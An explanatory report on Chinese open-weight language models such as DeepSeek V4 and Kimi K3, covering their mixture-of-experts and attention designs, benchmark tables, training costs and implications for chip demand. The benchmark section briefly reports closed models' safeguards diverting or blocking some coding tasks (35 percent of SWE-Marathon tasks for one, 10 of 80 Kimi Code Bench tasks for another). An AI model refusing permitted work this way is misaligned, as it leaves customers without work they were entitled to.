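# Chinese open-weight AI models: how close they are to the frontier, what they cost, and what they mean for chip demand

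## The labs, the models and why chipmakers watch them

Open-weight AI models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Since January 2025, a small group of Chinese companies has released a series of these models that score close to the best American ones, often at much lower prices. Semiconductor investors follow them because every answer from a model uses computing time on expensive chips. A model that does the same work with less computing might reduce the number of chips the world needs, or it might make AI so cheap that people use far more of it.

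### What a lab releases and what it charges for

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine which token it predicts. The largest Chinese models now have trillions of parameters.

A developer can publish those numbers or keep them private. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes closed models as available only through the developer's own product or an approved application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Claude and GPT work that way, and closed American models have mostly set the frontier, the best performance of any publicly available model at a given date. Users can run an open-weight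 model on any hardware large enough to hold it and train it further for their own purposes.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, calls a model open source only if it comes with its training data and code, and classes DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen as open-weight only. Developers use the terms more loosely. DeepSeek (2025), for example, announced its R1 model as "fully open-source". It released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and also permitted distillation, the training of another model on R1's outputs. Kimi K3's custom licence is more restrictive. Lambert notes that companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass $20 million in revenue.

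A file of that size is too large to use on a laptop, so many customers pay someone else to run the model. The API price is the posted rate for this service, in US dollars per million tokens, and it usually has several parts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists $3.00 for input, $15.00 for output and $0.30 for "cache-hit" input. Output costs more because the model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can process a prompt's tokens in parallel. A cache hit means the server has kept its intermediate results for text it processed earlier and doesn't have to compute them again. The developer and its partners set the price of a closed model, while any company with the chips and the right licence can offer an open-weight model for less than its developer charges.

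### Training, inference and mixture of experts

Training is the computing that makes a model, and inference is the computing that runs it for users. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes it useful through worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours for training on the H800, an accelerator (a chip for AI computing) that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, and post-training took about 5,000. The total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

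A lab can release a new model by doing more post-training on an existing one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing used for post-training, so Moonshot did not have to pay for pre-training again.

Most of the leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" network, each token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, many layers hold a set of parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their weighted outputs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, or about 5.5 percent, which are called the active parameters. Moonshot has gone further with Kimi K3, which has 896 experts and effectively uses 16 for each token.

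*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), connects this design's popularity in China with the shortage of advanced chips there, because it gets more performance out of limited computing in both training and use. The design saves arithmetic but does little to reduce memory needs, since the chips have to hold all the experts and the model may use any of them for the next token. Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and Moonshot recommends linked groups of 64 or more accelerators to serve the model efficiently.

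### Benchmarks, agents and the harness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A held-out test is a benchmark whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train for them. Older benchmarks consist mostly of questions to answer, while many newer ones test agents.

An agent is a model run in a loop by software called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes an action, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the text so far, and the model writes the next action. The loop continues until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code are harnesses for programming.

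So a score on an agent benchmark reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can vary within a single table of results. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, for some tests and in Claude Code for others. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it compared K3's score in Kimi Code with each rival's best score from any harness. Buyers can also mix models and harnesses. DeepSeek (2026) advertised its V4 models as ready to run inside Claude Code, which lets programmers switch models without switching tools.

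Agents use many tokens. In one Moonshot showcase, K3 went through more than 120 rounds of revision and over 2,800 web searches and page fetches to produce an interactive report on the history of specialised AI chips. Each turn also sends the accumulated text back to the model, so the cache-hit price matters a great deal. Moonshot reports a hit rate above 90 percent in coding work. Many models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers generally charge for that text as output. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost a customer quite different amounts for the same job.

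### The labs and their releases

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup whose R1 model drew the attention of investors outside China to the country's AI labs. Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, was two years old when it released Kimi K2, according to Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025, according to Luong. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, which overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. MiniMax trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange and was developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model in mid-2026, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, which cites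 Reuters. Xiaomi, the phone maker, publishes its MiMo models under the MIT licence.

The releases that matter most for the argument about chips are these:

| Model | Lab | Announced | Weights available | Parameters: total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | December 2024 | 671 billion / 37 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | same as V3 |
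| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | Pro: 1.6 trillion / 49 billion; Flash: 284 billion / 13 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion / 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 16 of 896 experts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | same as K3 |

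The two date columns match until June 2026 and differ after that. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers three days before it published the weights. The wait was eleven days for Kimi K3, whose download Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, dates to 27 July. It was twelve days for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had promised those weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release the next morning. Until the weights are published, an "open" model is in practice closed and has a single seller. The gap also makes it harder to measure how far open models lag or how markets react to them, since either date is defensible.

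### From a model to a chip order

A popular model affects chip sales through several industries. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design the processors, known as accelerators. Foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in mainland China, manufacture them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside each processor and holds the model's weights. Cloud companies buy the finished machines and either rent them out or run models on them. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI capital spending in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. A Bank of America estimate for China went as high as $98 billion.

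Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips to China. The chip rules keep the best training hardware from Chinese labs, and the equipment rules limit what Chinese foundries can make in its place.

How much computing a model requires comes down to one line of accounting:

$$\text{computing needed} = \text{training computing} + \text{tokens served} \times \text{computing per token}$$

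This is true by definition, for one model or for the whole industry, over any period. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it serves, and about six for each token it trains on. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and serving one token takes about 74 billion. Inference therefore overtakes training after some 44 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model trained on. Training makes up most of the total for a model with few users, but very little of it for a very popular one.

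The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computing per token as the text gets longer, and for very long texts it can take more than the rest of the model. DeepSeek redesigned attention for V4 so that the model works from a compressed version of the earlier text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that, with a million tokens of text in view, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computing per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

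With everything else in the identity held constant, that 27 percent means the same service needs about a quarter of the computing. This is the bad news for chipmakers, and a cheap training run also suggests lower demand for chips. Many investors read R1 this way in January 2025, when Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

Usage does not stay constant, however. With computing per token at 27 percent of its old level, usage has to grow 3.7 times to bring total computing back to where it was, and any growth beyond that raises the total. More generally, total computing rises if a 1 percent fall in the cost of a token brings more than a 1 percent rise in the number of tokens. That would benefit chipmakers, whose sales have kept rising since R1. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects customisable AI to sell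 more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

The terms of the identity also change together, so any single number is hard to interpret. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters to V4-Pro's 49 billion, gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed more reasoning tokens. By the rule of thumb, Flash uses as much computing as Pro once it generates about 3.8 times as many tokens. Labs can also use an efficiency gain to build a bigger model. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about three times as much computing as training V3.

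A low price is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure how much computing a model uses. A lab can charge less because its model needs less arithmetic, it accepts a lower profit margin, or someone else pays part of the bill. Luong describes Chinese subsidies for both data-centre electricity and users' access to models. If the whole price cut comes out of the lab's margin, computing per token stays the same while usage probably rises, so the direct effect is more demand for chips.

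Axios points out that cheaper models which handle most business tasks would make it harder for American labs to justify premium prices and the enormous investments that depend on them. Chip orders could therefore fall even as the world uses more tokens. The identity also counts operations regardless of whose chips perform them, but Nvidia, AMD and Huawei care mostly about whose chips are used. Open weights let outsiders compare chips, since anyone can run the same model on rival hardware and time it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now includes Kimi K3 in its dashboard of inference hardware.

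## What the developers report: scores, design and training cost

The labs supply most of the numbers in that identity. They give many design details, which anyone can check against the published weights, but are much vaguer about cost. Their benchmark tables need the most careful reading, because a lab usually runs some of the tests itself and copies the other scores from rivals and leaderboards.

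### DeepSeek's scores

When DeepSeek released R1, it compared the model with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full the month before. R1 scored 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 97.3 to 96.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It trailed 71.5 to 75.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 90.8 to 91.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, describes the two models as broadly at parity on mathematical and scientific reasoning. The scores don't support a much stronger claim, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and R1's lead there equals less than a fifth of a problem. DeepSeek also used OpenAI's reported scores for o1, because it could not easily run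 o1 from mainland China.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concludes that it trails the best models by roughly 3 to 6 months, an estimate interpolated between these two generations of rivals. The two older models date from November and December 2025, so in April 2026 V4-Pro had passed models about five months old, and its lag on these tests was probably somewhat shorter than that.

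The estimate in months covers only reasoning, and V4-Pro's standing against closed models varies on other tasks. It still trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge, and DeepSeek rates it slightly below the best closed models on public agent benchmarks. In DeepSeek's internal agent evaluation, it scores above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also reports a lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long inputs. DeepSeek attributes the reasoning scores to longer reasoning, so some of V4-Pro's performance comes from using more tokens, which increases the computing needed for inference.

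### Moonshot's tables

Moonshot AI is similarly frank in its launch post for K3. It ranks the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and admits to a "noticeable gap" in user experience. The detailed scores are harder to interpret.

K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the nine coding tests in Moonshot AI's model card and Fable 5 on three, but each win over Fable 5 has a caveat. The margin on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is only 0.3 points. On ProgramBench, which asks an agent to recreate a program from its compiled form and documentation, K3 leads by one point, but Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and took Fable 5's score from Vals AI, an outside tester. K3 leads 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming jobs, but Fable 5's safeguards diverted requests on 35 percent of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered its score.

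K3's table compares models tested under different conditions. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well an agent can improve another model through further training, Moonshot ran K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on H20 chips, a weaker design that Nvidia made for China. It copied the scores of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from official runs on H100s. K3's lead over GLM-5.2, 36.6 to 34.3, may therefore understate the real difference. Cost can also limit which rivals are included. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot tested Claude 4 Sonnet but not Claude 4 Opus on one multilingual coding benchmark because Opus would have cost too much to run.

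How much does the harness matter? For a few tests, Moonshot reports K3's score under two set-ups, and the results are close (the second DeepSWE score comes from that test's official leaderboard):

| Test | Set-up in the table | Other set-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5, Kimi Code | 67.3, mini-SWE-agent |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (in-house coding) | 72.9, Kimi Code | 73.7, Claude Code |
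| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2, older text compacted | 90.4, full text kept |

Differences of this size could reorder K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the three scores lie between 88.0 and 88.8, but they can't explain a ten-point gap. An incompatible harness could lower K3's score by more, so an outsider could get a worse result from the same weights. Moonshot trained K3 with its own earlier reasoning included at every turn, and it warns that quality can become "highly unstable" if the harness fails to pass that text back. Moonshot therefore has a legitimate reason to test K3 in Kimi Code.

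How answers are graded can affect scores more than the harness does. VESSL reran four benchmarks on *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, its repackaged version of K3 in a different 4-bit number format. On AA-LCR, which has 100 questions about long documents, this version scored 82.0, compared with 74.7 for the original. The new format rounds more coarsely, so it is unlikely to have made the model better at reading. VESSL warns against treating the difference as an improvement, because it used a language model as the judge and did not check that judge against a control run. The 7.3-point difference is larger than K3's 4.7-point lead over Fable 5 on the same test. Chance also affects scores. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, VESSL calculates a margin of two standard errors as 3.6 points, and K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score within 1.5 points of one another.

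Refusals can also distort a ranking. On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 to K3's 72.9, but Moonshot reports that 10 of the 80 tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity guard. If those ten tasks counted as failures, its score on the other 70 would be about 74. The 64.8 is a fair result for a customer who needs the blocked tasks done, but it's a poor measure of ability.

The table for K3.1 Pro has the same problems. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reproduces six rows and points out that they mix Moonshot's own tests with outside scores, under different conditions:

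| Test | K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | 64.4 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 43.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| BenchCAD with tools | 92.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |

The last row is the most informative. K3.1 Pro trails GPT-6 Astra by 30 points on command-line work in scientific computing, but leads it by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests general command-line work. Nothing in K3's paired scores suggests that a harness could produce a gap that large. The row is also more credible than the ones where K3.1 Pro wins, because Moonshot had good reason to leave it out.

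One possible explanation is Moonshot AI's training method, which it describes as reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, starting from K3's existing weights. That should help most with the kinds of work the training covered. The results that Franzen quotes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, fit this pattern. From K3 to K3.1 Pro, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13 to 67 percent, while the score on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, rose only from 23 to 25. Moonshot's own figure for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is slightly lower than the independent one, so it doesn't appear inflated. The gain matters for chip demand because it came without any change in the model's size. Each token takes the same arithmetic as before, although a longer agent session may use more tokens.

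### Computing per token

K3's released files show where its parameters are. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter post on the technical report, explains the expert layers. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which an expert layer first compresses to 3,584. The router then picks 16 of the 896 experts, and the layer combines their outputs and expands the result back to 7,168 numbers. Two "shared" experts process the uncompressed list for every token, so the others don't each have to learn the same common operations.

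VESSL counted 247,296 expert matrices in the download, three for each of the 896 experts in each of 92 layers. Each matrix is 3,584 by 3,072, so they hold 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters. The 16 chosen experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The rest belong mostly to attention and the shared experts, which every token uses. Moonshot therefore can't make the model much cheaper to run just by choosing fewer experts, because halving the number to eight would save less than a quarter of the computing per token.

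The table below compares the main models, assuming about two operations per active parameter. It includes Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, for contrast.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Operations per token (billion) | Relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 | 26 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 64 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 74 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 80 | 1.1 |
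| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 | 98 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 104 | 208 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 810 | 10.9 |

K3.1 Pro has almost seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per token, because it uses a mixture of experts. K3.1 Pro, the newest model here, still needs nearly three times as much computing per token as R1. R1, which reached frontier scores with very little computing in January 2025, is therefore a poor guide to how much computing Moonshot's flagship needs.

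genaiassembling's newsletter analysis, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, interprets K3's report as a reply to V4's. DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the computing needed to process long texts, while Moonshot AI argued that open models had stalled at around a trillion parameters and would fall further behind closed ones unless they also scaled up pre-training. Moonshot claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, meaning that it gets more capability from each unit of training computing. The company used the gain to build a bigger model, with more than three times K2's active parameters.

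The number of chips a model needs depends on how long they wait for data as well as how many operations they perform. A large mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts across many chips, so the system has to send each token to the right ones and collect the results. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that splits the experts into small batches, or waves, and sends the tokens for the next wave while the chips compute the current one. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times on general inference, and tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Because the same operations take less time, a given service needs fewer accelerators.

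### Four-bit weights

Memory is the other constraint. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes. K3's actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and the released format explains why. Moonshot stores weights in MXFP4, a format that keeps each number in 4 bits and adds a shared 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits. VESSL's inventory shows that only the routed experts use it. Attention, the shared experts and the remaining parts stay at higher precision, which the following sum takes to be 16 bits:

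$$2.72 \text{ trillion} \times \tfrac{4.25}{8} \text{ bytes} + 0.057 \text{ trillion} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.45 + 0.11 = 1.56 \text{ terabytes}$$

So "4-bit" accurately describes about 98 percent of the parameters. The same model would take up about 5.6 terabytes if every parameter were stored at 16 bits.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely can harm it. Throughout post-training, Moonshot instead used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the model learns weights that work in the coarser format. VESSL notes that even the model's 4-bit version does not fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have about 1.1 terabytes of memory combined. An operator needs two such servers to run it.

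Storing weights at low precision doesn't necessarily speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek also stores V4's routed experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit values, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that current hardware runs this combination no faster than 8-bit by 8-bit. Future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at it. For now, the benefit is that the weights take up less memory and are faster to read. The choice of 4-bit format also affects speed. In a comparison of two 4-bit versions of the same model on the same sixteen H200s, VESSL's version produced 327.5 tokens per second, 18 percent more than the original's 277.7.

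### Attention over long texts

The table of operations per token leaves out attention, which is a reasonable shortcut for a short question and a bad one for an agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens behind it. In ordinary attention, the model turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token $t$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far and uses the results to weight their values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output is

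$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}$$

The model reuses each token's keys and values for every later token, so it stores them in a KV cache, which grows with the text.

Without compression, the cache for a single million-token conversation would be about three times the size of the model itself. K3 has 96 attention heads, which perform this calculation side by side. codepointer calculates that storing every head's keys and values would take 49,152 bytes per token in each layer. Across 93 layers and a million tokens, that comes to 4.6 terabytes.

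K3 reduces this in two ways. The first, multi-head latent attention, comes from DeepSeek's V2 model. A layer that uses it stores one short summary per token, shared by all the heads, and rebuilds their keys and values from it when needed. The summary takes 1,152 bytes, about 42 times smaller than the full set of keys and values. If every layer used this design, the million-token conversation would need about 107 gigabytes.

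Linear attention goes further and removes the growing cache altogether. If the model drops the exponential and the division, and simply weights each value by $q_t \cdot k_i$, it can rearrange the sum:

$$o_t^\top = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i^\top = q_t^\top \Big( \sum_{i \le t} k_i v_i^\top \Big) = q_t^\top S_t$$

The query is now outside the brackets, so the model can add each token to the running matrix $S_t$ as it arrives and then discard its key and value. In K3, $S_t$ is a 128 by 128 matrix for each head, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. But old information gets mixed together in the matrix. To manage this, Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, updates the matrix in three steps for each token. It first shrinks the matrix's entries, at a separate rate for each of the 128 rows. It then erases what the matrix returns for the new key and writes the new value in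 its place.

A matrix of fixed size still can't return an exact passage from far back, so K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its layers and keeps latent attention in the other 24. A million-token conversation now needs about 28 gigabytes, so the same spare memory can hold nearly four times as many as with latent attention in every layer. Conversations below about 2,900 tokens take more memory, because the fixed matrices are larger than the cache they replace. Moonshot AI claims up to 6.3 times faster text generation at a million tokens, which is plausible as a best case, since the memory saved also lets a server handle more conversations at once.

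These 24 layers still need a lot of computation. With keys and values 128 numbers long, each head needs at least 512 operations for every earlier token. At a million tokens, that adds up to about 1.2 trillion operations per new token, nearly six times the 208 billion in the table. Attention starts to need more operations than the rest of the model at about 180,000 tokens or sooner. If all 93 layers used ordinary attention, it would need 4.6 trillion operations per new token at a million tokens.

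DeepSeek's solution for V4 is to keep the exponential weighting but compare each query with fewer cache entries. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that alternates between two kinds of layer. Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of each small block of tokens into one, using weights learned in training. A lightweight indexer, which works in 4-bit arithmetic, then scores all the merged entries against the current query, and the layer performs full attention on only the highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks and attends to all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

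At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's and about 2 percent of what a common configuration would need. V4-Flash uses 7 percent of V3.2's cache and 10 percent of its operations per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a 40-layer model that uses a revised form of compressed sparse attention in all but the first two layers, which attend only to recent tokens.

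DeepSeek presents V4's efficiency as a way to make longer tasks and longer reasoning practical, and V4.1-Flash as a way to bring long-running agents to more uses. It hopes the usage term of the identity will rise as the computing term falls, so that the savings don't leave chips idle. This is also a sales pitch, and DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much usage will grow.

### What training cost

The most famous number in this debate is a multiplication. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* counts 2.788 million hours on H800 chips and assumes a rent of $2 an hour:

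$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The chip-hours include 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, in addition to pre-training and post-training. The cost figure is chip-hours multiplied by rent, so it leaves out salaries, data, buying a cluster, and earlier research and trial runs.

This was the cost of V3, the base model for R1. Taboga cites a later, peer-reviewed account that puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at about $294,000. The two total $5.87 million for the computing in the final runs. Taboga compares this with Stanford's AI Index estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

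On these figures, Meta's Llama cost about 30 times as much to train as V3. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, but Llama uses about 11 times as many parameters per token, so V3's mixture-of-experts design explains most of the difference. The remaining factor of nearly three must come from how efficiently the chips ran and the price of chip time used in each estimate. DeepSeek's claim can therefore be explained without a secret breakthrough, and the ratio of 30 exaggerates its engineering advantage.

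SemiAnalysis made the best-known case against the $5.576 million figure in January 2025. It argued that the number covered only the chip time for one training run and was a small part of what the model had cost. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It put the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It also said that the research for just one part of the design, latent attention, had taken a team months and a lot of computing.

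These are outside estimates of a private company's hardware, and the fleet also served users and the hedge fund. They don't contradict DeepSeek's $5.576 million, which is roughly what it would cost to repeat the training run with a method that is already worked out. SemiAnalysis's larger figures describe what a lab needs to develop such a method. Investors who wanted to know how many chips such a lab buys needed an estimate like SemiAnalysis's, but in January 2025 many of them reacted to the $5.576 million.

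Moonshot's costs have caused similar confusion on a smaller scale. In November 2025, press reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, at $4.6 million. According to Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, chief executive Yang Zhilin said the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

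For the newer models, a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, converts training operations into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours. With Epoch's figure for the chip's peak speed, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that implies a utilisation of about 35 percent. The table uses the same utilisation and $2 per chip-hour for the other models. Moonshot's launch post and model card for K3 don't give the number of training tokens, so K3's two rows use the counts for K2 and V4-Pro.

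| Model | Training tokens (trillion) | Operations | H800-hours (million) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 | $4.8 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 | $16 million |
| Kimi K3, if it used as many tokens as K2 | 15.5 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 | $16 million |
| Kimi K3, if it used as many tokens as V4-Pro | 33 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 16.7 | $33 million |

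The estimate for K2 is close to the unofficial $4.6 million reported in the press, which suggests that the press figure was also an estimate of the final run. The estimates for V4-Pro and K3 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they assume the same chips, rental price and efficiency as V3.

These figures are also likely to be too low, because they cover only pre-training. Post-training took just 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours, but it has grown since. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled them into one. Moonshot trained nine such specialists for K3, according to genaiassembling, and created 51.2 million small virtual machines for its agents to practise and take tests in. K3.1 Pro then added substantially more post-training, but Moonshot has not given the cost in dollars.

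Even $33 million is only about a ten-thousandth of the $350 billion that four American companies put into AI capital spending in 2025. A final training run has little effect on chip sales, whether it costs $5 million or $50 million. The servers alone in the research fleet that SemiAnalysis tried to count are worth nearly 50 times as much as the $33 million run, and a popular model's total inference cost keeps growing for as long as people use it.

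## Independent indices that state the gap in months

Developers choose which tests to report for their own models, but outside organisations run the same tests on every lab's models and combine the results into an index. The index shows how long ago a closed model first reached the score that an open model has today. This capability lag matters for chip demand because it is roughly how long a closed lab can sell an ability that nobody offers more cheaply, and those sales help pay for its chips. Published estimates range from just over one month to seven months, mostly because analysts compare different models on different tests.

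### Building an index

Artificial Analysis publishes one of the most popular indices. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, as a weighted average of nine tests:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, from 0 to 100, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. Some tests use other scales, so their results need converting first. AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, produces an Elo rating, as in chess, partly because language-model judges compare two models' work side by side. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,500 gets 50 percent. The test has a weight of 15 percent, so this result adds 7.5 points to the model's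 index score.

The choice of tests and weights is a judgement, and Artificial Analysis revises it often. It released eight versions between June and November 2026. When it launched version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that newer, harder tests separate the leading models better. Harder tests also lower scores, so one model can have several:

| Model | v4.0 (April 2026) | v4.1 (July) | v4.3.2 (October) | v5.0 or 5.0.1 |
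|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52 | 44 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 44 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 44 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 55 | 46 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The July column uses K3's launch results from Artificial Analysis (2026), which put it 13 points above K2.6 on the same version of the index. K3.1 Pro beat K3 by 11 points, also on a single version. The launch scores of Moonshot's best model rose only from 54 to 55 between April and October because they come from different versions of the index.

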